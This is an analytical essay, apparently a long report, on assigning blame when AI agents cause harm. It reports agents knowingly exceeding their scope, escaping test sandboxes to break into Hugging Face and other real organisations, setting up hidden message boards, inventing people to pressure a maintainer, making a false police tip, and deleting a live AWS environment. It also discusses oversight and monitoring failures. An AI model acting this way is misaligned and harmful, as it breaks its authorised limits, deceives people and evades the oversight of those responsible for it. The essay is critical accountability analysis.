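| 4–5 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI found the takeover, shut the service down and began repairs |
| 7 July | Started new runs | OpenAI had approved the restart |
| 8–9 July | Set up a new message board and reached the internet again | Nobody at OpenAI raised an alarm |
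| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 16–17 July | Continued to attack OpenAI's own systems | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in; OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| 19–21 July | Took administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI received an alert, connected its agents to Hugging Face and said so publicly |

On 27 June, a security tool reported suspicious activity in the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

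That run came before the ones that reached Hugging Face. Stopping it would not have been enough to prevent the break-in, because OpenAI shut down and repaired the service a week later, and agents in the new runs found another way out. By letting the run continue, OpenAI mainly lost a chance to learn what its agents were doing. People at OpenAI had now seen a message board twice, in late May and on 27 June, but the leaders who handled the shutdown on 5 July either did not know about it or did not see why it mattered. If they had, they might not have restarted the evaluations two days later.

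OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August. The technical report says that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter summary, says that they "should have". The summary's wording goes further because it admits that OpenAI ought to have responded earlier, not just that it could have.

The summary also calls the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks" and mentions in passing that the models had fewer safeguards than usual. The evidence supports this, but OpenAI's sentence makes the models the subject and leaves out who reduced the safeguards. A fuller version would be "OpenAI tested its models without their usual safeguards, and they broke the rules of the test and attacked another company."

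### Did the models go rogue?

For the Replit deletion, the test of "went rogue" was whether the agent had got around a technical restriction or used a password nobody had given it. OpenAI's agents did both, so the phrase is accurate for them, though incomplete. Several commentators still reject it.

The lawyer and novelist Wood argues in *When AI ‘Goes Rogue,’ Who Is Accountable?* that the agent was "perfectly obedient" to an objective its designers had got wrong. He thinks calling the agent "rogue" turns decisions about access and monitoring into a story about a machine's personality. He was relying on OpenAI's preliminary disclosure. Others read the early evidence similarly, and Fortune (2026) reported in late July that the models may not have considered their actions cheating.

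METR's findings a month later contradict both. Each agent had instructions to use only the intended weakness and a warning that any other method would fail. METR also had the reasoning that agents wrote down before they acted, which was missing for Replit. One agent noted, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few agents declined to take part, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the rest did. None alerted a human, and METR found at most six that considered it.

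METR's evidence has a weakness. The transcripts were so long that its staff left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR admits that these agents made mistakes and that it cannot rule out deception. If anything, METR worries that they were too charitable to the agents they were reading about, so the bias probably didn't make those agents look more disobedient than they were.

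Wood could reply that the agents obeyed their training, which had rewarded them for passing tests by any means that worked. That is partly true, but it changes the meaning of "obedient". A salesperson who invents orders to earn a bonus is responding to an incentive the employer designed, but we wouldn't call that obedience. The attack also didn't help the agents' scores. Many of them already had a way to produce the flag, and OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, because they feared it would reject a flag obtained by the wrong method.

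Wood's main point holds even if the agents did not follow instructions. People at OpenAI decided what the agents could access and how closely to monitor them, and a company can be responsible for a product that acts against the company's instructions.

In *There are no “rogue” AI agents*, the journalist Higgins (2026) makes a narrower claim about incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September. Agents doing routine research had got into outside databases, including Australian and US government ones. He argues that "rogue" implies breaking a prohibition, and that these actions were unexpected but "not restricted". His evidence is a post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that mentions a review of how the agents used the internet, but the post does not show what the agents' instructions were. The claim is also false for the Hugging Face incident, where both the sandbox and the instructions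 restricted the agents.

Restrictions set by outside parties also count. A private database, for example, is closed to strangers even if nobody has told the agent to stay away. Anthropic's October 2026 report on unintended actions by its Claude models concerns restrictions of this kind. According to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), the models had exploited basic software flaws to run commands, submitted forms they should not have, and bypassed restrictions to access certain public data. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, adds that this happened during tests and internal use, and that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

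Anthropic's word "unintended" means that the company didn't want the behaviour, which leaves open whether it had allowed it. Where a model bypassed a site's restriction, "rogue" may be fair from the site's point of view even if nobody at Anthropic had forbidden the bypass. The word fits poorly in another incident, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a police department a tip about a homicide. The model wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area," which cannot have been true. The tip form was presumably open to anyone, so the model didn't bypass any restriction. Saying that it made a false statement to the police is both clearer and more damaging than saying it went rogue.

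Wood and Higgins both worry that the word "rogue" lets companies escape blame. The coverage of OpenAI's August report gives some reason to doubt that the word does so by itself. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, uses "rogue" in the headline but presents OpenAI's inadequate monitoring as one of the main findings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* makes the company the subject of its headline and reports the same failures. Both reporters had a detailed document to work from. In July, when only OpenAI's first statement was available, no reporter could have mentioned the 27 June alert.

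### When people told the models what to do

Ahmed also quotes the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objected to the phrase on BBC radio in August. Seth said that in "the Anthropic case" the agents "were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do".

Seth was presumably talking about three incidents Anthropic had disclosed on 30 July. These also happened in hacking tests where models had to find a hidden flag. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the prompt told each model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the test environments, the models could reach the internet, and they gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that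 a later review raised the count to four incidents, all in environments from the same partner.

Seth is mostly right about this case. Like the pilots of Flight 447, the models had false information from a system they had not set up. Blaming them for attacking what they took to be a practice target would make them a moral crumple zone.

The three models behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same company in four runs, recognised in each that the company's systems were real, and never stopped for that reason. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a booby-trapped software package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then convinced itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. All three had received the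 same false assurance about the internet, so it cannot explain why only one stopped. Anthropic rightly warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison, but they are still evidence against the claim that the models did "exactly what human beings told them".

On 30 July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model. It revised that assessment on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which also named two faults in the models. One was motivated reasoning, in that the models may have interpreted new evidence in a way that let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm on the real internet to complete a narrow task.

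A developer sells its model, so it may find it less embarrassing to admit that a test environment was badly configured than that the model is reckless. If so, saying that the models only did what people told them protects the developer's product, which is the reverse of what critics of the word "rogue" expect. Anthropic deserves credit for revising its view in public, and for writing in July that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. But a critic who had repeated the July version to hold the company to account would have been defending its model.

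### Harm "without specific prompting"

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported an incident that Seth's description doesn't fit. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models in July 2026. In 10 runs, AISI found 19 actions against real people and organisations that nobody had approved. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. When its proposal needed approval, it invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused.

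AISI wrote that it had never seen deception and autonomy appear so clearly in the real world "without specific prompting". That is accurate, because nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, though AISI had not told it to avoid deception either. AISI had also deliberately given the agents open internet access and had the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond its scope. AISI acknowledges all this and accepts that its choices partly enabled the behaviour.

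The missing instruction is a weak excuse for the model. Employers don't normally tell new staff not to invent colleagues who agree with them. If a model needs such a warning, the need comes from the model's own behaviour, and it is also a reason to include the warning. The mistaken prompt doesn't fully explain the behaviour either, since some agents did the same when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly. AISI calls the evidence mixed on whether the agent understood that the people were real.

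The incident also allows a rough comparison between models with the same access. The figures imply that 9 of the 43 runs with Anthropic's Mythos 5 (21%) included unapproved actions, compared with 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. Some of the other models may also have lacked the skill to take such actions. Even so, open internet access alone does not easily explain why most of the misbehaviour came from one model.

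Reporters did not always keep AISI's wording. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) kept "unsanctioned", but the line under the headline said that, according to the institute, the models "went rogue". AISI had stressed that no agent broke out of its test environment. "Unsanctioned" is the better word here because it means only that nobody approved the action and leaves open whether anybody had tried to prevent it.

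### Tracing a tendency to its training

To show that training produced a tendency, a developer can change the training and see whether the behaviour changes. Anthropic did something close to this in August. It further trained a model on 80 real training tasks that it had identified as open to cheating, then put the model into simulations based partly on the OpenAI and AISI incidents. Another model simulated the outside world, so the tested model's actions had no real effects.

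The retrained model tended to break out of its simulated sandbox and attack simulated companies. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This is better evidence than the graphs in OpenAI's report, which show bad behaviour rising during training but not what would have happened with cleaner tasks. However, the experiment tested Anthropic's model in invented situations, so it shows only how OpenAI's model could have acquired its tendency. METR's investigation did not cover training, but The Decoder reports that METR would like more thorough investigations to remove parts of the training data and test whether the behaviour changes.

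People can contribute to a model's bad behaviour during training. In April, Anthropic had stopped changes to its training tasks for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as reward hacking or broken instructions. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automatic warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed tasks in use longer than they should have been. A fault in a model, like a missing backup, can therefore follow a warning that somebody overruled. Investigators who find a bad tendency in a model still need to find out who trained it and what they knew.

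### The responsibility gap and the 27 June decision

A developer might accept all this and still deny that anyone is to blame. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for this kind of case in 2004. The argument is that we can fairly blame people only for what they could control and foresee. The maker of a learning machine does not write the rules it ends up following and may be unable to predict what it will do, so the maker meets neither condition.

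Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. If such a weapon commits an atrocity, the programmer did not choose it, and the commanding officer could not have predicted it. The weapon chose it in some sense, but nobody can punish a weapon in a way that matters to it.

The decision of 27 June looks like a good example of such a gap. The on-call staff traced an alert about suspicious network activity to a hacking test, where such activity is expected. No outside company had yet reported any harm. OpenAI describes what happened in July as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking others without authorisation, so the staff had no precedent. They also had no control over what the model had learned in training.

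One reply is that people can be blamed for what they did earlier. A driver who falls asleep can no longer control the car, but we blame the driver for setting out exhausted. Similarly, if the staff on 27 June lacked information, somebody had decided what information they would get. OpenAI already used software to monitor the written reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but had not extended it to these evaluations. The team that saw the message board in May did not make its significance clear to the people who would later need to know.

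Blame normally requires people to foresee the kind of harm, but not the exact route the agents took to it. Defenders of the gap can answer that if nobody could foresee the break-in on 27 June, nobody could foresee it in May either, but this isn't convincing if the kind of harm was foreseen. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it had built the sandbox's controls partly to prevent "unauthorized or uncontrolled outbound network activity". It had therefore foreseen that agents might get onto the internet, and the harm followed when they did.

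Another reply is that some jobs carry a duty to act on warning signs, whatever caused them. A lifeguard has to watch and respond without predicting which swimmer will get into trouble, and someone on call for security has a similar duty. On this view, the on-call staff had a duty to find out more before they let the run continue, even though they had not trained the model and could not predict what it would do.

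A duty like this is fair only if the person who holds it has enough authority and information, and it's unclear whether the on-call staff had either. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who must respond to a warning, who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. This suggests the old rules were not clear enough, which shifts much of the blame from the person on duty to the managers who defined the duty. Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts from its reasoning monitors, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The 27 June alert came from a different kind of tool, but a similar rule would have required staff to pause the run, because they had already established that the activity was real.

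Each incident also makes later ones easier to foresee. This counts little against the decision of 27 June, which came before any of the summer's public disclosures, but it counts much more against the decision to restart on 7 July. By then OpenAI knew that agents in an earlier run had taken administrator control of an internal service. It had repaired the weakness they used, but the agents were still willing to look for weaknesses.

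After OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July, other organisations also had less excuse. Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July and stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, once it found signs of trouble. AISI's incident ran from 25 to 28 July, in tests with open internet access and no live monitoring. AISI admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". But it ended every run within an hour of its security alert on 28 July. The alert exposed an obvious attack on an outside project, so the choice was easier than the one OpenAI's staff faced in June.

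Sparrow concluded that it would be wrong to use weapons if nobody could fairly be held responsible for what they did, and Matthias saw giving up such machines as one option. Neither offered the responsibility gap as an excuse. A company that uses it as one accepts their premises but ignores the implication that such machines may have to be given up. If OpenAI could not predict or control what its agents would do, it had a strong reason not to run tens of thousands of them at once without monitoring what they wrote.

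A smaller gap in responsibility may remain, because few people would have predicted that hundreds of separate agents would organise themselves, assign one another work and take risks for the group. It seems fair to blame OpenAI less for the scale of the attack than for the missing monitors and the restart. But this only affects how much blame OpenAI deserves, and OpenAI is still the party to blame.

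### Why the same fault can excuse a user and not a developer

OpenAI was the only user in the Hugging Face incident, but most failures involve a user other than the developer. Suppose the office manager at the accounting firm had been careful and given the agent a password that opened only the folder of duplicates, but the agent ran into an error, found an administrator's password in an old email and used it to delete the client's records. Suppose also that the developer's tests had shown the model using passwords it hadn't been given.

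The model's tendency now shifts some of the blame from the office manager to the developer. She restricted the agent sensibly and had no way to inspect or change its training. The developer produced the tendency, knew about it, and could have trained the model differently or warned its customers more clearly. Ordinary people seem to reason this way too. In Carro and Lagnado's bank-hacking experiments, people blamed a careless user less once they knew the developer had tested too little.

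An account that stops at "the model malfunctioned" rightly excuses the user but leaves out the developer's part in the malfunction. It should mention the developer and, if possible, what the developer knew, as in "The model used a password it had found, which its developer had seen it do in tests."

Not every user can claim this excuse. AISI was using Anthropic's model when Mythos 5 invented its fake identities, but it had chosen to test without the usual filters and with open internet access. Because AISI had the model precisely to find out what it might do, Anthropic's faults do not fully excuse it. AISI's choices do not excuse Anthropic either, which counted the incident among those that revealed faults in its models.

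Users also learn from published incidents. When PocketOS left its token in a file in April 2026, the main public warning was a passage in a long technical document about the model. By October, newspapers had reported several cases of agents using credentials that nobody had given them. An office manager who now leaves an administrator's password in an old email that an agent can read has a weaker excuse than PocketOS had.

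## When the nearest employee or user is blamed instead

The person nearest the agent may have had as little control as the pilots of Flight 447. Blaming that person can also protect the same company that would have benefited from blaming the agent. Someone who has learned to distrust "the agent went rogue" may still be too quick to accept that a person made a mistake, which sounds more honest because a person, unlike software, can answer for a mistake.

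### Amazon, Kiro and "user error"

Kiro is an AI coding agent that Amazon built, uses internally and sells by subscription. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro had played a part in an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, the previous December. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, four sources told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro change a system that customers used, that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and that the interruption lasted 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person operating them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS normally required.

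Amazon replied that the cause was "user error", specifically "misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the disruption affected only one service, Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of its 39 regions. It also said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that an engineer had been using a role "with broader permissions than expected". A role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on to do a job.

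The two sides also disagree about a second incident, which the newspaper's sources linked to another Amazon tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". But The Decoder also reports that Amazon said the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that an incident did occur, perhaps in an internal system.

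Amazon had good reason to object to some of the coverage. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* ends with a joke about readers who can't log in to Spotify or Discord, though nobody had claimed that this incident took down either one. But Amazon called the event "brief" without saying that it lasted 13 hours, which is a long time for anyone who needed the service.

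### What "user error" leaves out

Amazon's explanation is more useful than "the agent panicked" because it identifies something people can check and fix. It is also probably true, though incomplete. The newspaper's sources contradicted their employer but also described an agent with a lot of access, and a fact that both sides of a dispute accept is usually the most reliable part of the story. A role with narrower permissions could have blocked the deletion whether an agent, a script or a tired engineer attempted it.

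The misconfigured role doesn't rule out AI as a contributing cause, because the environment would have survived if Kiro had proposed a smaller repair. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence" because the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a manual change. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made this error but didn't in this case.

AI's involvement could be a coincidence only if an engineer with the same role and the same problem would have been about as likely to delete the environment. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. That is relevant, but it is weak evidence unless someone at Amazon has compared how often mistakes happen with and without those tools, and Amazon's public statements include no figures.

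The word "user" is also vague, because Amazon has not explained who set the role's permissions or who had expected them to be narrower. If the engineer knew how much the role allowed and used it for convenience, like the office manager who handed over an administrator's password, then "user error" is a fair description. But if an administrator had set up the role and the engineer didn't know how much it allowed, the main error was the administrator's.

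Medsker and Virmani (2026) warn in *The accountability vacuum*, published on AIhub, that "autonomous behavior" can become a "terminal explanation", which seems to account for a failure without identifying anyone responsible. "User error" can end an inquiry in the same way, because it identifies the user but not the people who decided what a single user's error could destroy.

One such decision was to let an agent inherit its operator's permissions. A company usually gives an experienced engineer broad access because it trusts that engineer's judgement, which the agent does not inherit. An individual engineer would not normally set that policy for all of AWS. In its defence, Amazon told CRN (*AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*) that users configure what Kiro may do and that by default it "requests authorization before taking any action". If so, either the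 engineer approved the deletion or somebody had turned off the authorization requests. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which suggests the requests were off, but Amazon has not said which happened.

Afterwards Amazon added what it called "numerous safeguards", including mandatory peer review for production access, and The Decoder also mentions staff training. The Decoder finds these measures hard to reconcile with the claim that the problem was simply user error. That criticism is only partly right, because adding a reviewer is a sensible response to a user's mistake. But the new rule also suggests that the way AWS had organised its work allowed one person's mistake to cause an outage. The Stack points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer", or whether the rule covers access by an agent. If a colleague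 only approves the engineer's access and Kiro then inherits it, the review ends before Kiro chooses what to delete.

Employees also faced pressure to use the tool. Amazon reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* describes this as a goal for Kiro, while Gizmodo describes it as a goal for AI in general. In February, Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'* relayed a report that Amazon tracked how often its employees used AI tools and considered this when evaluating them. By May, Amazon had reportedly told staff that how much they used AI would not affect their performance reviews. But some employees still worried that managers were watching, and one described "so much pressure" to use the tools, according to Roytburg (2026) in *‘That doesn’t sound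 very healthy’*.

Later that month Amazon shut down KiroRank, an internal leaderboard of AI use on which employees had been inflating their scores with pointless tasks. Senior vice president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. Amazon said that a group of employees had created the leaderboard informally and never meant it to encourage AI use for its own sake.

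None of this shows that the engineer in December used Kiro to meet a target. Most of the reports of pressure came months later, and a developer can meet a weekly target with one harmless request. But if managers reward people for using a tool, they share responsibility for how readily people use it. Amazon could ask the engineer why Kiro was doing that job. Its internal postmortem may already explain this, but Amazon never released it, as TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes.

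With the disputed parts attributed, a short account could read:

An AWS engineer used Amazon's Kiro agent with a role that had broader permissions than Amazon expected. According to four people who spoke to the Financial Times, Kiro deleted a live environment, and AWS had not required a second person to approve the change. Amazon attributes the outage to user error and has since made peer review mandatory.

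### A better answer in March

Amazon used the phrase "user error" again in March 2026, after several outages of its retail website. It said that only one outage involved AI tools, and that in that case an engineer had followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI", which is hard to reconcile with that description, but it also admitted that its own systems had let the engineer's error have "broader impact than it should have".

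This admission makes the March statement fairer to the engineer than the statement about Kiro. It still acknowledges the mistake, but adds that Amazon's systems should have contained it. Readers can then ask about those systems and about who was supposed to keep the wiki up to date.

Other details of the March outages remain in dispute. The Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting and reported that somebody had removed a reference to "GenAI-assisted changes" from the later one, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The removal might have been meant to protect Amazon's AI tools, or it might have corrected a mistake. Amazon says the newspaper had to correct some of its own claims. The newspaper also reported that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Amazon denied this,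 according to *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026). Under such a rule, senior engineers would share responsibility for any bad changes they approved.

### Who has a reason to name whom

In the Kiro case, Amazon made the product, deployed it, ran the infrastructure and employed the user. Blaming Kiro would have hurt the reputation of a product Amazon sells, and blaming the infrastructure would have worried its cloud customers. An unnamed engineer's mistake was probably the least damaging explanation. The newspaper's sources may have had motives too. Gizmodo reports that Amazon's engineers would rather use outside tools such as Claude, so some of them may have been happy to see Kiro criticised.

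When separate companies fill these positions, each has a convenient explanation. The table lists the explanation each party is most likely to give, what that explanation tends to omit, and the evidence that would test it.

| Who is giving the account | Convenient explanation | What it may omit | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who lost data | The supplier's agent went rogue | Access the customer granted, backups it didn't keep | The credential's permissions, the date of the last backup |
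| Deployer | The AI malfunctioned, or an employee was careless | Who approved the access, who set targets for using the agent | The history of changes to the role, the approval rules |
| Company selling the agent | The user configured it badly | Default settings, warnings from earlier users | The settings as shipped and as they stood that day |
| Infrastructure provider | The command came with a valid credential | Missing delays, credentials that are too broad | The documentation at the time, earlier complaints |
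| Employee who ran the agent | It acted on its own | What the employee approved or switched off | The log of the session |

The same party may also give different explanations to different audiences. A deployer may tell its customers that the AI malfunctioned and its insurer that an employee was careless. Reporters can also hesitate over whether to attribute a failure to the human or the agent. Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, first writes that the founder of PocketOS "accidentally deleted" his company's database and then corrects this to "more precisely, his AI agent did".

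A company that sells an AI agent has an interest in blaming the user, which is a reason to check its account but doesn't make the account false. Users do misconfigure agents, so the company will sometimes be right, and it may be the only party with the logs to prove it. Readers who dismissed every explanation that suits the person giving it would also dismiss most true ones, since people who are not at fault want to show that they aren't.

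Some people also give accounts that go against their own interests. Replit's chief executive promised to separate the databases his own product had combined, and Alexey Grigorev blamed himself when an agent deleted his site's database. Such admissions deserve more trust than excuses, but people may admit a small fault to distract from a larger one. Amazon's claim that Kiro asks for authorisation by default serves its interests, but anyone with a fresh copy of Kiro can test it. Outsiders can't check what the settings were on the day of the outage, so it is worth pressing Amazon for evidence of them.

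### Does every agent need a named owner?

One popular way to stop people from shifting blame is to give each agent a named human owner before it starts work. In September 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG published their expert panel's responses to the statement "Responsible governance that treats agents as autonomous decision makers will fail." According to *The Moral Crumple Zone* (SmarterArticles, 2026), 21 of the 29 experts agreed (55%) or strongly agreed (17%), while 17% disagreed or strongly disagreed and 10% were neutral.

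Many in the majority worried about the excuses such governance allows. Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore described the result this way: "The model recommended, the agent acted, the human shrugged." Amit Shah, who runs the AI company Instalily.ai, called it "blame laundering with better vocabulary". Tshilidzi Marwala of United Nations University strongly disagreed with the statement, arguing that treating agents as autonomous doesn't necessarily make governance fail. Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management would rule out treating them that way for high-stakes decisions but thought it could be fine elsewhere.

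The 72% is a small panel's opinion of a bluntly worded prediction, so it isn't evidence of how often such governance has failed. In an earlier survey by the same two organisations, according to BCG, 69% of executives thought companies would have to manage differently to hold agentic AI "accountable for its decisions and actions". That wording implies that an agent can be held accountable, which most of the panel's quoted members deny.

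Agreeing that an agent can't take responsibility doesn't settle which human should. In the article, Elizabeth Renieris of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and her co-authors recommend "Name a human accountable for every decision" and "Govern the system, not the agent", the second meaning that responsibility should extend to the developers, the deployer and the people who decided what the agent was for. SmarterArticles sees a tension between the two, because a company can write down a name far more easily than it can trace responsibility through a whole system, and courts and newspapers will look for the name first.

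The two recommendations are compatible if "accountable" means having to find out what happened and explain it. A company can fairly give that duty to one person in advance, but who deserves the blame can't be decided until the agent fails, because it depends on who controlled what at the time.

The case for naming someone to take on the first duty is strong. When OpenAI's staff traced an alert to their own agents on 27 June, they let the run continue, and OpenAI later had to clarify who could stop a run. An owner with clear authority might have stopped it. An owner also has a personal reason to ask awkward questions before anything goes wrong, such as why an agent that only needs to read invoices can also delete them.

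Some workers already answer for AI systems they don't control. SmarterArticles describes interviews that Christine Lee, Bilge Mutlu and Min Kyung Lee conducted with 16 Americans in healthcare, finance and management. In some jobs the AI made the decision, such as whether to approve a loan, and the worker had to explain it to the customer. The researchers call these workers "explainers-of-record". One finance worker complained that the system "kind of leaves us in the dark". The researchers chose contrasting cases and interviewed only workers, so the study can't show how common this is. But a person named as the owner of an AI agent could easily end up in the same position.

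### What an owner needs for the blame to be fair

An owner needs the authority to refuse to deploy the agent, narrow its permissions and stop it without a superior's approval. The engineer who started Kiro could presumably have stopped it, but if AWS policy gave agents their operators' permissions, the engineer probably couldn't change that policy. Usage targets can also weaken an owner's authority. Someone whose manager counts how often the team uses an agent will find it harder to switch the agent off, even if their job description allows it.

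The owner needs to know what the agent's credentials allow, what it will do without asking, and what has gone wrong with similar agents. The owner also has to be able to tell when the agent is failing, which is difficult. In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) reports on a study of 48 physicians who classified heart sounds with help from an AI. As the researchers reduced the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to zero, the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% of the physicians volunteered that the AI had got worse, and 37.5% said so when asked directly.

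One group of physicians had to form their own opinion before seeing the AI's answer, which is commonly recommended to keep people alert. In the last and worst stage, they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. This was a single laboratory task with an unusually abrupt failure, but it suggests that a company shouldn't rely on an owner's vigilance, and should measure the agent's error rate and report it to the owner.

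An owner's signature can also be weak evidence that the owner made the decision. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 data analysts work with an AI agent on a policy question. Several decisions each had two defensible options, and a coin flip determined which one the agent favoured. The analysts went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

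More than half of the analysts in this experiment rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not a mistake. But after a failure, someone who saw the recommendation as their own might sincerely accept all the blame, and investigators would have to compare that person's explanation with what the agent had written earlier.

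Suppose an agent asks its owner for 150 approvals a day and each takes two minutes to check properly, for a total of five hours. If the owner's other duties leave only one hour, the owner can check 30 requests properly and will click "approve" on the other 120 without doing so. The company created that shortage of time when it set the owner's workload, so it shouldn't treat each click as a considered decision.

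People also stop reading approval requests once they become routine. Neely (2026), in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*, cites Kowalkiewicz's observation that after about twenty requests "you just approve". Neely suggests fewer requests, a short list of actions that nobody may approve automatically, and a second check by a different system. Deleting a live environment would obviously belong on that list.

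An owner who lacks one of these things can still deserve some blame, especially for not telling anyone. Suppose the accounting firm had named its office manager as the agent's owner. If she asked for a password that opened only the duplicates and a partner refused to pay for the setup, the partner deserves most of the blame for the deletion, even though she is the named owner. If she knew how to make such a password herself and could have done it in ten minutes, it is fair to blame her for not doing so. The firm should therefore keep the owner's requests and the replies to them in the same file as the owner's name.

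## What the law does with blame placed on an AI system

A file like that may end up in court, but no court can make an AI agent pay. An AI system is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it, and it has no money to settle a claim. If a jury thought the accounting firm's agent was 15% to blame for the lost records, somebody else would have to pay that 15%, or the client would go without that share of the compensation.

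Real verdicts can't show which of these happens, because American jurors can't assign a share of fault to an AI. For *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, researchers at the University of Maryland and the University of Missouri–Kansas City therefore asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide the fault twice, first with the AI as an option and then without it.

### Dividing the fault with and without the AI

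The participants first had to learn what counts as fault in law and pass a short test on it. An act counted as fault only if a reasonably careful party would not have done it, the harm would probably not have happened without it, and the harm was a foreseeable result of that kind of act. These conditions are simplified versions of what a claimant has to prove in a negligence case.

Each participant then judged two of four fictional lawsuits. In each, a victim who had lost $100,000 was suing both the person who had used an AI system and the company that developed the system and offers it to the public. The study's term for that company is "deployer", but "AI company" is clearer, because "deployer" could also describe the accounting firm, which put another company's agent to work.

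One of the four cases closely resembles an ordinary agent failure. The owner of an electronics store shares a server with a neighbour who runs a restaurant. The store owner manages the server but doesn't label the files, and ignores two emails from the hosting company recommending its free backups. The neighbour gives an AI system the server's password and asks it to fix the restaurant's slow website. The AI finds the server full and assumes that order data more than a week old is useless. It deletes that data, most of which belongs to the store, without asking.

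In another case, an editor uploads the manuscript of an unpublished novel, and an AI system then repeats parts of it to strangers. In the last two, a scammer uses a fan's fake recordings of an influencer to stage a kidnapping, and a man with a kidney condition falls ill after a friend advises him to fast. The researchers wrote these two so that the AI company played no part in causing the harm.

In the first phase, participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI company and the AI system. In the second phase, the researchers told them that the AI system was not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again among the other three. In the third phase, participants learned how their percentages would translate into money and answered again.

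Of the 190 participants who passed an attention check in both of their cases, 69 (36.3%) assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one. Participants blamed the AI more often when the AI company's product had contributed to the harm. They did so in 39.6% of answers about the novel and 37.1% of those about the deleted data, compared with 15.6% for the fake kidnapping and 9.5% for the fasting.

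Some participants clearly thought of the AI as separate from the company that made it. One gave the AI 65% of the fault for the deletion because it hadn't checked with anyone first, and gave the company no separate blame because "it wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Yet the company had built a system that could delete files without asking. Here the blame fell on the machine instead of its maker, whereas in Elish's cases it fell on the human operators. Another participant gave the AI 35% of the fault but added that it could delete the files only "if the parameters from the deployer allow it to".

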